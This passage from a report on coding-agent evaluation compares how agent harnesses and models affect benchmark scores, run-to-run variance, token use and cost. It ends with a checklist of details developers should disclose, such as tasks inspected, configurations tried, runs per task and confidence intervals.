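No harness was best for every model. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness typically altered 13% of outcomes, the same as rerunning with no changes, while changing the model altered 26%. The DeepSeek results show how a single run can mislead. In the first run, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 3.4 points, which would have been statistically significant on its own. Over both runs, the lead was 1.8 points and not significant.

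The harness also had real effects, but they depended on the model. OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, probably because it does not ask the model to continue when a reply reaches the length limit, but with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash it led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks. A harness tuned with one model therefore needs a new test with another. Larger gaps in other studies may partly reflect how well each harness was connected to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one.

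Costs varied more than scores. With GLM-5.3-Flash, each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode. With Claude Opus 5.5, the cost per attempt differed by only 8% between the cheapest and most expensive harness. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, compared with about 800 for mini-SWE-agent. However, mini-SWE-agent can still use more tokens overall if the model takes more steps in it.

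*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026), a smaller study, found an even wider range of token use when it ran two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Across the harnesses, resolve rates were 48% to 50% with one model and 38% to 46% with the other. OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, another open-source harness.

That 40-fold difference in tokens may partly reflect how the harnesses count them. With the first model, Goose's total averages roughly 700 tokens per turn, which is implausibly low if the harness resends its instructions and the conversation every turn. Goose may leave repeated input out of its count, while OpenCode includes it. Providers also charge much less for repeated input, so the difference in price may be smaller than the difference in tokens.

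### What to report

A reader can judge a coding-agent score much better if the developers disclose the following:

- Tasks inspected. This includes any tasks whose logs, tests or fixes the team read, and published analyses of test tasks that influenced the design.
- Configurations tried. The count should cover abandoned versions and any earlier tuning of the harness that the team started from.
- Runs per task, and whether the score is an average or counts a task as solved after any success. In Ye, Liu and colleagues' *Claw-Eval* (2026), which ran every task three times, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average score, but Claude Opus 4.6 passed the most tasks on all three attempts.
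- Selection rule. The report should name the tasks that decided which version to use, and state whether the team fixed the rule before seeing the results.
- Harness version, together with the model version, time and cost limits, and whether the agent had internet access.
- Known exposure. Readers need the dates of the tasks and of the model's training data, and any signs that the model remembers the fixes.
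- Intervals. For a comparison, this means an interval for the difference on the same tasks, calculated with repositories as the units, and a rerun of the unchanged harness to show how much scores vary by chance.
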